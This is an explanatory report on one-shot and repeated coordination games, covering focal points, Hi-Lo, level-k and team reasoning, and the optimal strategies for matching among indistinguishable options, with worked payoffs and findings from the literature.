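# One-shot and repeated coordination games: how repetition turns chance agreement into intended cooperation

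## What changes when a game is played more than once?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a coordination game, the players do best when their choices fit together, and there is more than one way to make them fit. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, though either side would do. When a telephone call drops, one caller should ring back while the other waits. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) starts from everyday examples like these. People usually face such problems many times, and what they remember from earlier rounds can help them in later ones.

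In the simplest case, two people stand on opposite sides of a wall with two identical doors, so one person's left is the other's right. Each picks a door without talking to the other, and both win a prize if they pick the same one. Neither has a reason to prefer either door, so each may as well toss a coin. Two of the four equally likely combinations are matches, so the pair has a one-in-two chance of winning. A match tells nobody anything about the players' skill or intentions, because two coin tosses would match just as often. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, call the general version "choice matching games", in which the players must pick the same item from any finite set of options that they cannot at first tell apart. With ten doors, the chance of a match on the first try falls to one in ten.

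Painting one door red would give the players a focal point, an option that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. *Communication and action predictability* gives the example of Karl's Church for two people who forgot to fix a meeting place in Vienna. A second round also makes the doors distinguishable, because both players know what happened at each door in the first round. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) analysed games in which players use precedents, earlier outcomes known to both, as focal points.

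### Four games

A payoff matrix lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. One player picks the row and the other picks the column, and the row player's payoff comes first in each cell. Usually only the order of the numbers matters (3 is better than 2), but their sizes also matter when a player has to weigh risks. The matrix for the doors looks like this; the door numbers are for the reader, and the players do not have them.

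| Pure coordination | Door 1 | Door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Door 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Both players choosing Door 1 is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to Door 2 alone would get 0 instead of 1. Both choosing Door 2 is an equilibrium for the same reason. A less obvious equilibrium is for both players to toss a coin, because every way of choosing wins half the time against a partner who tosses a coin. Since all three are equilibria, the concept is not enough to determine what the players should do.

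In the battle of the sexes the players still want to match but disagree about where. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* gives the example of a couple with a free Saturday. Chris would like to see an opera and Pat prefers a monster truck rally, but each would sooner go with the other than alone. With Chris choosing the row:

| Battle of the sexes | Opera | Truck rally |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
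| Truck rally | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both players insist on their favourite event, they spend the evening apart. Goodwill doesn't help, because if both give way they are still apart, each at the event the other would have liked.

The stag hunt adds danger. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
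| Hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Both prefer the first, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if a player thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* cites psychological research in which people saw most of their social interactions as resembling this game, so it may be closer to ordinary life than the hunting story suggests.

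The stag hunt becomes the prisoner's dilemma if a single payoff changes. A hunter who goes after hares while the other waits for the stag must earn 5 instead of 2.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3 if he cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if he defects). Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off cooperating. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, used the similarity between this game and the stag hunt in a laboratory experiment. Their participants earned 20 cents each for joint cooperation and 10 each for joint defection, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The experimenters varied only T, the payoff of a lone defector. At 10 or 15 cents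 the game was a stag hunt, and at 25 or 30 it was a prisoner's dilemma. Within the stag hunts, cooperating requires more trust when T is higher, because a player should cooperate only if she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is above 10/(30 − T), which is one half when T is 10 and two thirds when T is 15.

### Rounds, histories and strategies

Each of these matrices describes a stage game, which people may play once or repeatedly. In a repeated game, players play the same stage game for several rounds and can remember the earlier ones. The record of those earlier rounds is the history. After two rounds at the doors, the history might be "I took Door 1 and you took Door 2; then we both took Door 2."

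In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives a choice for every history that could arise, rather than a single choice of door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls it a "program of play", and it is fixed in advance. For the doors, "Toss a coin until we match, then stay at that door" is a complete strategy. A rule may call for a random choice, as this one does before the first match. A short rule can also cover many histories. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy for just three rounds must provide for 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, counting the empty one at the start.

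Players also have to weigh later rounds against the present one. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. If δ is 5/6, a payoff of 1 counts for 5/6 today if it comes in the next round and 25/36 if it comes in the round after that. A payoff of 1 in every round for ever counts for 1/(1 − δ) = 6. The discount factor can represent either impatience or the probability that there will be another round. Duffy and Fehr used the second interpretation in their experiment by having participants take turns rolling a die after each round. The game ended when someone rolled a six, so games lasted six rounds on average and players never knew during a round whether it would be the last.

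### Missing knowledge and missing incentives

Players in a coordination game don't know which option the other will choose, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma lack an incentive to choose the option that is good for both. Suppose that just before a player chooses, someone she trusts tells her what the other player is about to do. In the game with the doors, this solves her problem. Likewise, Chris goes to the truck rally if he hears that Pat is already on the way there, and a hunter who hears that the other is waiting for the stag does best to join him. In the prisoner's dilemma the tip doesn't help, because she earns more by defecting whatever the other player does.

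The word "cooperation" is used for both coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas, and specialists do not always distinguish the two. *Coordination / Cooperation*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, treats them under one heading. In the study of international politics, *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticized the "mistaken tendency" to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of collective action. Psychologists were slower to study coordination. In the Harvard Gazette article *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Kyle Thomas, then a doctoral student at Harvard, explained that helping someone at a cost to oneself poses an obvious evolutionary puzzle, while acting for mutual benefit seems to pose none. Yet he said people still face "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem" when they try to coordinate.

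Thomas and his colleagues tested how much the knowledge matters by varying what players knew about an opportunity to work together. Participants played butchers and bakers who could earn a small but certain profit alone or try to earn more by combining hot dogs with buns. When a player knew of the opportunity but did not know whether the partner did, about 15 percent tried to work together, and changing the payouts or the number of people made no difference. When players also had some knowledge of what their partners knew, about 50 percent tried. When a loudspeaker announced the opportunity to everyone, 85 percent did. The announcement created common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on.

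When a coordination game is repeated, each finished round gives both players evidence at once, because both have seen the result and know that both have seen it. This makes a round much like the public events in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. In that study, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked people to judge what two characters knew after witnessing an event, such as a car crash, in each other's presence. Participants were 87.7 percent confident that the characters knew of the event, and still 72.5 percent confident about a belief with six layers of knowing about knowing. Players who see the same result may still draw different conclusions about what comes next. After a match at Door 1, as Goyal and Janssen point out, one player may expect both to stay there while the other expects them to take turns.

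When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, a player's choice in one round can affect her payoffs in later rounds, even though the stage game and her knowledge of it stay the same. A player who defects on a cooperating partner gains 2 in that round, taking 5 instead of 3. If the partner's strategy is to defect from then on, she can get at most 1 in each later round, instead of the 3 that continued cooperation would have brought her.

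But the two problems can occur in the same game. Once the threat of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile in a repeated dilemma, both cooperating and always defecting can be equilibria, because two players who always defect still have no reason to change on their own. Each player must then guess whether her partner will cooperate. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* makes the general claim that institutions such as punishment convert other social dilemmas into coordination dilemmas. In laboratory evidence reported in *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found that people who chose stag in a simple stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. They infer that these people are less troubled by uncertainty about what a partner will do. The finding is a correlation, so some other trait could explain both behaviors, but it is what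 one would expect if establishing cooperation in a repeated dilemma partly requires players to coordinate on it.

### Same partner, new partner, training

Researchers use "iteration" for at least three different arrangements, and results from one do not carry over automatically to the others.

In the simplest case, the same two players meet in every round. Everything a player has seen is evidence about her partner, and her responses affect that same partner. The two people at the doors are in this position if they stay paired.

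Partners may also change. Duffy and Fehr put their participants in groups of ten and paired them anonymously and at random within the group for every round. A player in such a group learns what its members tend to do, which can be enough to pick a door or a side of the road. Punishing a defector is harder, because the person who defected on her has probably been paired with someone else. One remedy is to let new partners see how a player has acted before. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II*, study a large population playing the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, where each player carries a record of her own past actions. Her current partner can see that record but not what her earlier partners did, and so cannot tell from it whether an old defection was unprovoked or a response to a partner's defection.

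A developer may train a learning program by having it play a game many thousands of times and adjusting it after each episode, but this does not necessarily make the game a repeated one. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses agents that learn in a one-shot dilemma by keeping only two numbers, an estimate of what cooperating earns and an estimate of what defecting earns. Such an agent cannot store what its partner did last time, so it cannot base its next choice on that, and its partner faces no retaliation. However often the agents experiment with the other action, mutual defection remains the only outcome in which each agent's preferred action is the best reply to the other's. More episodes improve the agents' estimates of the payoffs but do not turn the one-shot game into a repeated one.

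In some studies, agents learn as they play. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two agents that repeat a stag hunt without knowing the payoff matrix and learn from the outcome of each game. They settled on the stag when they learned slowly and were prone to mistakes. To interpret any such result, a reader needs to know what the agent can remember when it chooses and whether its current partner is the one it learned with.

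### Chance matches and intended cooperation

In a chance match, the players choose independently and neither has any reason to expect the other's choice. Such matches can happen repeatedly. Two people who toss coins to choose between the two doors have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching in all of ten rounds. Goyal and Janssen call this kind of coordination "unsatisfactory", because one wants a match to be assured and it is unclear what the players learn by tossing coins for ever. They instead require that, from some round onwards, the players choose one particular matching pair with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

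That standard describes a pattern of behaviour but doesn't specify what produces it. Most of game theory does the same. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that calling an action "chosen" implies only that an alternative was available, not that anyone deliberated. Corals use the full moon to release their eggs and sperm at the same time, which De Freitas and colleagues give as an example of coordination without any thought about other minds. Two people who return to the same door out of habit would also match in every round, and each would keep using it even if the other left.

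Intended cooperation requires more. As a working definition, each player does her part because she expects the other to do his, and would act differently if she expected otherwise. The second half of this definition can be tested by giving a player good reason to think that her partner will switch doors and seeing whether she switches too. A player who meets the definition will switch, while one acting from habit will not. A player could also meet the definition if the pair had fallen into taking the two doors in turn, a pattern that Goyal and Janssen's standard excludes. Philosophers who write about acting together often require more than matching expectations, and this report addresses their objections later.

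## How well can players coordinate in a single round?

Two players who choose at random from k equally attractive options match with probability 1/k, because the second player has one chance in k of choosing the same option as the first. Two people who each name a whole number from 1 to 100 at random will match once in a hundred attempts on average. With three players, the chance that all match falls to 1/k², because both of the others must choose the first player's option.

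People's tastes and habits raise the chance of a match. If a share p₁ of a population favours the first of k options, p₂ the second, and so on, two people from that population match with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ². This equals 1/k when every option is equally popular and exceeds it otherwise. For example, if 70 percent of people say heads when asked for heads or tails, two of them will both say heads 49 percent of the time and both say tails 9 percent of the time, so they match 58 percent of the time without either considering the other's choice. An experimenter who finds a match rate above 1/k therefore still has to show that people were trying to match.

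### Schelling's questions

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he put several coordination problems to an informal sample of people. In one problem, two players each named heads or tails and won only if their answers matched. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in the first player's role and 15 of the 22 in the second player's role. A random pair with one person from each group would match about 58 percent of the time. A common habit of saying heads would explain this result just as well as an attempt to coordinate.

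In a harder problem, three players each put the letters A, B and C in order and won only if all three orders matched. There are six possible orders, so three random choices would match once in 36 attempts on average. In the three roles, 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 people wrote ABC. If one person were drawn at random from each role, all three would have written ABC about 55 percent of the time, though here too habit may explain much of the agreement.

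Schelling's best-known result came from asking students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. This is difficult to attribute to habit, because few people would give that answer if asked to name any place and time in New York. A library or a bar would have worked just as well, but the station was a traditional meeting place, so each student could expect a stranger to think of it too.

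Schelling thought that finding a focal point took imagination more than logic. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, recalls Schelling's example of a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. They may both head for the lost-and-found counter because the same joke occurs to them, or each may work out where they would have agreed to meet had they thought of it earlier. The clue needn't be sensible, as long as both players recognize it. Schelling argued that "some rule must be used if success is to exceed coincidence", so it is rational for the players to follow the best rule they can find.

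Schelling called his sample "unscientific". In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked his questions in a laboratory, paid participants according to their success, and confirmed that people coordinate well on focal points.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Researchers measure agreement with the coordination index, which is the chance that two different people drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1). Suppose 50 people split 30, 10, 6 and 4 over four options. The sum is 870 + 90 + 30 + 12 = 1,002, and dividing by 50 × 49 = 2,450 gives 0.41. In a large group spread evenly over the four options, the index would be 0.25. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options.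 Random choice gives a normalised index of about 1 however many options there are, while the group of 50 scores 1.64.

The index alone can't distinguish a group that tries to match from one whose members happen to be alike. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) addressed this by varying the instructions. They tested around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. Under the instruction to "pick", people just chose an answer. Under "guess", they predicted what a randomly paired participant would choose, and under "coordinate" they tried to give the same answer as a partner who was also trying to match them. The "pick" score shows how much people agree by accident, so the amount by which the "coordinate" score exceeds it is a better measure of what they achieve by trying.

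The best answer can change with the instructions. Suppose a list contains three beach resorts and one industrial town, and players are asked where they would spend a holiday. Hardly anyone would pick the town. Someone guessing another person's pick would name the most popular resort. But two people who need to match may not know which resort is the most popular, while both can see that the town is the only item that isn't a resort, which makes it a good focal point.

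People in Amsterdam did broadly change their answers in this way. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to language models, which coordinated at least as well as people in Amsterdam but less well than people in Nottingham. They then sorted the original human answers by what made each one stand out. The Amsterdam participants tended towards extreme items when they picked or guessed. When they had to coordinate, they moved to items that stood out for another reason, and they matched more often. A language model did the sorting, so it is only a rough guide to what people noticed. Still, similar tastes alone would not explain why the answers changed when the aim did.

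### The Hi-Lo problem

Game theory has trouble explaining this success, and the trouble is clearest in a game that looks too easy to need explaining. In Hi-Lo, two players must match, and both prefer the same match. Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, gives it these payoffs:

| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost anyone would choose High. Both players choosing High is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that pays everyone most. But both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects her partner to choose Low does best to choose Low herself. With these payoffs, High is the better choice only if she thinks her partner is more than one-third likely to choose it. She easily believes that, but her reasoning is circular if she tries to justify it, because he will choose High if he expects her to, and she is still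 deciding what to do. Telling both players that the other is rational doesn't solve this problem, since two rational players who each expected Low would both choose Low, and their expectations would be correct.

Sugden illustrates the problem with two footballers. One has the ball and can pass left or right, while his teammate must run left or right at the same moment to meet it. If both go left they have a 10 percent chance of scoring, if both go right the chance is 11 percent, and otherwise it is zero. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right because that gives the team its best chance. The first player objects that right is only a good move for him if his teammate goes right too, and the coach has given neither of them a reason to do so. The players can face this problem even if they care only about the team's success, which is why the philosopher David Hodgson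 used the same game in the 1960s to argue against the view that each person should always choose the act with the best consequences.

Focal points run into the same difficulty. Suppose one of ten doors is red. Two players will certainly match if both choose the red door, but only one time in nine if both pick a plain door at random. If those are the two ways in which a player can see her choice, she is playing Hi-Lo, with a payoff of 1 for red and 1/9 for plain. Sugden credits the philosopher David Gauthier with first connecting the two games, in 1975. So whatever justifies choosing High would also justify choosing the red door, and we can't explain the second choice without explaining the first. Weirich makes the point about "hyperrational" players, who respond only to the payoffs of their options. For them, salience by itself is no reason to act, and neither is precedent. The philosopher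 Margaret Gilbert has raised similar doubts about precedent.

### Level-k reasoning

One explanation, level-k reasoning, keeps the idea that each player chooses a best reply but ends the chain of expectations at a level-0 player, who follows her inclinations without considering anyone else. A level-1 player assumes that her partner is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes a level-1 partner, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy theory, which is closely related, each player allows for a mixture of all the levels below her own.

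Suppose a level-0 player in Hi-Lo chooses by tossing a coin. Against her, High earns 1 on average and Low earns one half, so a level-1 player chooses High. A level-2 player expects High and also chooses it, as does every higher level.

In the game with ten doors, level-k reasoning can turn a slight shared preference into near-certain coordination, provided that players know which door is preferred. Suppose a level-0 player takes the red door 12 percent of the time and each plain door a little under 10 percent. Two level-0 players match about 10 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. But red is the most likely choice, so every level-1 player takes it, and two of them always match. The two levels correspond to picking and guessing in the experiment by Bardsley and colleagues.

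When two level-1 players meet, each wrongly assumes that the other isn't thinking about their partner at all. They predict each other's action correctly but misjudge the reason for it. Their success also depends on how they expect a level-0 player to behave. If they expected a level-0 player in Hi-Lo to choose Low more than two-thirds of the time, they would choose Low too, and so would players at every higher level.

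### Team reasoning

The coach in Sugden's story was answering the question "What should we do?", while his player wanted to know what he himself should do, given what he expected his teammate to do. In team reasoning, the coach's question is the right one to ask. Each player looks for the combination of choices that is best for both and then does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, both choose High, and at the ten doors, both take the red one. Neither player needs to predict the other's choice to find that combination.

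Hodgson was a founder of this approach, and the economist Michael Bacharach developed it. As Weirich presents Bacharach's account, people can frame a problem as one for individuals or for a team, and features of Hi-Lo lead them to see themselves as a team. Bacharach held that rationality permits team reasoning but does not require it. He also described hedged forms of team reasoning for players who doubt whether their partners reason the same way, because others may exploit a player who does her part unconditionally.

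Weirich objects that team reasoning can tell a player to act against her own preferences, even when those preferences already take everything into account, and he finds this hard to defend as rational. Bacharach replied that someone who has adopted the team's perspective doesn't see herself as acting against her preferences. Weirich answers that a person can be aware of both perspectives at once and notice the conflict. In Hi-Lo, though, the two players rank every outcome identically, so the objection matters more for games in which players' interests diverge.

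If loyalty to the team changed what a player wants, she would not need a second kind of reasoning. For example, if loyalty added 2 to each player's payoff for choosing High, whatever her partner did, High would give her 4 when her partner chose High and 2 when her partner chose Low. Low would still give her 0 and 1, so High would be better in both cases. This removes the puzzle by changing the game, and it raises the question of whether it is rational to acquire the new preferences.

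Weirich keeps the original payoffs and individual reasoning, and begins with intentions. A player can form an intention to choose High because having that intention does some good. If her partner knows enough about her to work out what she intends, he will respond by choosing High. She can expect this, so carrying out her intention is a best reply by the time she acts. Weirich restricts the argument to ideal players in ideal circumstances. He also assumes that they begin with some knowledge about each other but doesn't explain how they get it, which is the main difficulty for strangers in a laboratory.

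### Which kind of reasoning do people use?

Team reasoning and level-k reasoning both lead to High, so seeing people choose High does not show how they reached that choice. Bardsley and Ule (2017) note in *Focal points revisited* that much of the evidence that seems to support team reasoning might have a "less exotic" source, namely players who give the best reply to a partner choosing completely at random.

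A game with three options can distinguish level-k reasoning from team reasoning. Suppose that matching on the first or the second option pays both players 10, matching on the third pays them 9, and nothing except the payoffs distinguishes the options. A level-1 player expects her partner to choose at random, so she would earn 10/3 on average from either ten and 3 from the nine, and she chooses a ten. A level-2 player expects her partner to choose a ten, so she does too. But because the players can't tell the tens apart, two players who both choose a ten match only half the time and earn 5 on average. A team reasoner sees that the pair would do better if both chose the nine, which gives each of them 9 for certain.

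Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, ran experiments on games in which two of the three matches were identical except for their names and the third was best for a team. They varied the payoffs so that level-k reasoning led to the team's best match in some games but not in others. People were more likely to reason as a team when the team's best match divided the payoffs more equally than the other matches did.

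Of the two earlier experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, one strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People can probably reason in either way, and the problem in front of them seems to affect which they use. That would also fit the results of Faillo and colleagues, although neither study can show how a particular participant reasoned.

### A difference of one dollar

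In most of these games the players want exactly the same thing. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that labels are much less effective when the players' interests differ even very slightly. Participants imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student and chose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and a less famous building. When matching on either building paid both players the same amount, 90 percent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. Two people choosing independently at these rates would match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

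They then offered one player $101 and the other $100 for a match at one building, and reversed the amounts for a match at the other. This made the game a very mild battle of the sexes. Only 60 percent of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower. If that share was the same in both roles, the chance of a match was 0.52, barely above the 0.50 from tossing coins.

The extra dollar can't have had this effect through the incentives alone. It must also have changed what players expected of each other, or how they thought about the problem. A player who would earn $101 at the other building still does best to go to the Sears Tower if she thinks her partner is more than 101/201, or about 50.2 percent, likely to be there. Anyone who had kept their expectations from the equal game would therefore still have gone to the tower.

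Level-k reasoning can account for a change in expectations. If the difference in pay makes players stop thinking about the label, and they imagine a level-0 partner who tosses a coin, each level-1 player goes to the building that pays her the extra dollar. These are different buildings, so two level-1 players miss each other. A level-2 player expects this and goes to the building her partner prefers, so two level-2 players also miss each other. A level-1 player and a level-2 player do meet. A population with mixed levels would therefore match some of the time and miss often, even if no one was stubborn or greedy. The weak point is the assumption about level 0, because if players imagined a partner who leaned even slightly towards the famous tower, they would all go there.

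Players who reason as a team have no obvious reason to fail to coordinate here. The pair collects $201 in total at either building, and they can still use the tower's fame to choose between them. If people were reasoning as a team in the equal game, many of them seem to have stopped once the payoffs led the two players to prefer different buildings.

Unequal payoffs don't always make coordination harder. Sugden describes two people who must meet in London in 1910, at either St Pancras or Marylebone station, with equal payoffs for meeting at each. In one version, both would slightly rather be at St Pancras if they fail to meet. Schelling argued that the players should use that small asymmetry as a clue, because they need some basis for choosing. Both players prefer the same station, whereas in Chicago the extra dollar gave them reasons to choose different places.

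### What the players have to share

A match in a single round can meet the working definition of intended cooperation. A player does her part intentionally if she goes to the Sears Tower because she expects her partner there and would have gone to the other building had she expected him there, even if the two have never met. Going because she likes the view doesn't count. Level-k reasoners above level 0 do their part intentionally, since they respond to what they expect. A team reasoner does too if she would drop her part on learning that her partner was going elsewhere, as Bacharach's hedged forms of team reasoning allow. If she would go anyway, she meets only half of the definition.

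For this to work, the players must already see the options in similar ways. In the original version of the London problem, one person takes the train from Leicester and the other meets them at the station, and neither cares which station it is. Gauthier thought that travellers on the line would probably have known that the Midland Railway, which ran into St Pancras, had more frequent trains than its rival. Each could then treat the Midland as the obvious choice and expect the other to do the same. A visitor who had never seen a timetable would not have had this clue, however carefully she reasoned.

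Being close to one's partner does not replace this knowledge. In *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) found all three effects in pure coordination problems. Friends may know more about each other and still notice different things in a list. Even the closest friends would match only half the time at the two identical doors, because nothing distinguishes one door from the other.

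## How does one chance match become a rule for later rounds?

After two people play a round at the identical doors, they can tell the doors apart by what happened at each. Haller and Crawford worked out how players who want the same thing should use these differences. The best method depends on the number of options, and patient players can do better with three than with two.

### What a strategy may refer to

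The rule "Both take Door 1" would win every round, but the players can't follow it because only the reader sees the numbers. Haller and Crawford therefore restrict players to what they call attainable strategies. As Goyal and Janssen define it, an attainable strategy treats alike any options that a player can't yet tell apart, and players in indistinguishable positions follow the same strategy. In the first round, each player must therefore choose each of the k options with probability 1/k.

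Because both players must follow the same strategy, they cannot use a plan such as "one of us stays and the other switches". Both may know that this plan would work, but they have no way to settle who does what.

Each round gives the players more to refer to. Once they have seen each other's choices, they can base a rule on "the option we both chose" or "the option neither of us chose", and both will understand it the same way. They can also base a rule on "the option I chose", but after a mismatch this means a different option for each player, so following it produces another mismatch.

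It can be hard to decide which options are indistinguishable. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017), who extend Haller and Crawford's definition from two players to any number, warn that intuition misses many subtleties of symmetry. If three identical doors stand in a row, for example, players on opposite sides of the wall can both identify the middle one. The options in the rest of the calculations have no order, like buttons shuffled separately for each player.

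### Two options

With two doors, the players should toss a coin in every round until they match, and then keep returning to the door where they matched. Their first match is pure luck. Afterwards each returns because she expects the other to return, so the later matches can be intended. (Taking the two doors in turn would also keep them together.)

The chance that the players are still unmatched halves with every round. The chance that they have matched by round t is therefore 1 − (1/2)^t, which is 50 percent after one round, 75 percent after two and 99.9 percent after ten.

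After a mismatch, they must go on tossing coins even though each knows where the other went, because exactly one of them now has to change doors. If both stay, or both switch and so swap places, they miss each other again. Since one player's left is the other's right, a mismatch means that both chose the door on their own left or both chose the one on their own right. Any idea that occurs to one of them, such as "try the other side", may therefore just as well occur to the other.

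Suppose each player switches with probability s. The chance that exactly one of them switches is 2s(1 − s), which is highest, at one half, when s is one half, so no attainable strategy can beat the coin toss. Neither player can gain by abandoning it alone, because a partner who tosses a coin will be at each door half the time. Haller and Crawford prove more generally that optimal play of this kind is consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only her own strategy after any history, including histories the players never expected to reach.

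To compare games, we can measure the pair's discounted payoff as a share of what they would earn by matching in every round. Call this share V. Half the time they match at once and earn the full amount, which counts as 1. Otherwise they earn nothing in this round and face the same problem in the next, which is worth δV today. So V = 1/2 + δV/2, and solving for V gives

V = 1/(2 − δ).

If the game has a five-in-six chance of continuing after each round, as in Duffy and Fehr's experiment, V is 6/7, or about 0.86.

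### Three options

Adding a third option lowers the chance of a match in the first round from one half to one third. But suppose that one player chooses A and the other chooses B. If both repeat their own choice, or both switch to their partner's, they fail to match again. If both take the option that neither chose, they are certain to match at C in the second round, and they stay there from then on.

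Goyal and Janssen agree that, with three options, repeating the first match is the single best attainable strategy. If the players match at A in the first round, only repeating A guarantees another match. They can't plan to alternate, because nothing distinguishes B from C.

Each player chooses C because she expects the other to draw the same conclusion from their earlier mismatch. Habit can't explain a match on C, because neither player has chosen it before. So players can coordinate on purpose without an earlier success, and a mismatch can serve as a precedent if it leaves one option different from the rest.

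The payoff is easy to calculate. With probability 1/3 the players match at once and earn the full amount. With probability 2/3 they lose one round and match in every later one, which is worth δ. This gives

V = 1/3 + 2δ/3.

| Weight of the next round (δ) | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single round) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
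| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The two games are equally good when δ is one half. The three-option payoff minus the two-option payoff is (2δ − 1)(1 − δ) / [3(2 − δ)], which is positive whenever δ is between one half and 1. Players who care enough about later rounds therefore do better with a third option, even though it pays the same as the other two. They lose an average of two-thirds of a round before they match, compared with one round when they have only two options.

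### Paying for a useful precedent

Patient players may even choose an action that is bad in the present round. In some of the games Haller and Crawford analyse, players sometimes choose dominated strategies early on, hoping to create a precedent. A dominated strategy never earns more than some alternative and sometimes earns less.

Suppose two players face ten identical buttons and win when they press the same one. Each may also press nothing, which always earns nothing. In a single round, pressing nothing is pointless because a random button at least has a chance of winning. In a repeated game, pressing nothing can make sense. If one player presses a button while the other presses nothing, only one button has been pressed, so both can press it in the next round and match for certain.

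The players can't agree on who should wait, so each has to decide at random. Let δ be 5/6. If both always press a button, they match at once one time in ten. Otherwise they can toss coins between the two buttons they have pressed, as if playing the game with two doors. Their payoff is then 1/10 + 9/10 × 5/6 × 6/7, or about 0.74. Now suppose that each waits one time in three until somebody has pressed a button. There are three cases:

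- Both press a button with probability 4/9, and their prospects are again worth 0.74.
- One presses and the other waits with probability 4/9. They lose the round but match in every later one, which is worth 0.83.
- Both wait with probability 1/9, and they start again a round later.

Together these raise the payoff to about 0.77. The gain is small, and it disappears if the players have only two buttons or care little about later rounds. With two buttons, a player whose partner is pressing one of them has a 50% chance of matching it immediately, so waiting gives up too much.

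### Games that end at the first match

Some coordination problems end as soon as the players succeed. Two people who meet on a pavement and keep stepping to the same side need to get past each other only once. In games like this, the players don't have to decide whether to repeat a successful choice or alternate, so the only question is how to reach the first match quickly.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm solved this problem for two players and any number of identical options. They allow only strategies that ignore the names of options and players, much as Haller and Crawford do, and they credit the earlier paper with essentially finding the best play for two and three options. Two rules matter. Under "wait-or-move", a player whose first choice didn't match her partner's tosses a coin between those two choices in each later round. Under "loop avoidance", players avoid any choice that could leave them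 in a position equivalent to their current one. After a mismatch, this generally means trying an option that neither has used.

| Options | Lowest average number of rounds | Rule that achieves it | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1⅔ | Loop avoidance | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | Wait-or-move, among many others | No guarantee possible |
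| 5 | 2⅓ | Loop avoidance | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | Wait-or-move | 4, using loop avoidance |

Most of the table follows from the two smallest games. A first mismatch divides k options into two used and k − 2 unused. If both players go back to the used options, they are in effect playing the two-option game, which takes two more rounds on average. If both try an unused option, they are playing the game with k − 2 options. With five options at the start, three are unused, and the three-option game takes only 1⅔ rounds on average, so it is better to try an unused option. With six, four are unused, and the four-option game takes 2½ rounds, so it is better to go back to the used ones.

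With four options, both groups contain two options and neither is better. If one player goes back while the other tries something new, they don't match, but they create an option unlike the rest and can match on it in the next round. That also takes two rounds, so every mixture of going back and trying something new is equally fast, and there are infinitely many best rules.

By the same reasoning, when the players go on playing after they match, their best move after a mismatch depends on their patience, δ. If they start with five options and mismatch in the first round, they can choose again between the two options they picked or choose among the three they haven't tried. They should try a new option if δ is above one half and return to the first two if it is below.

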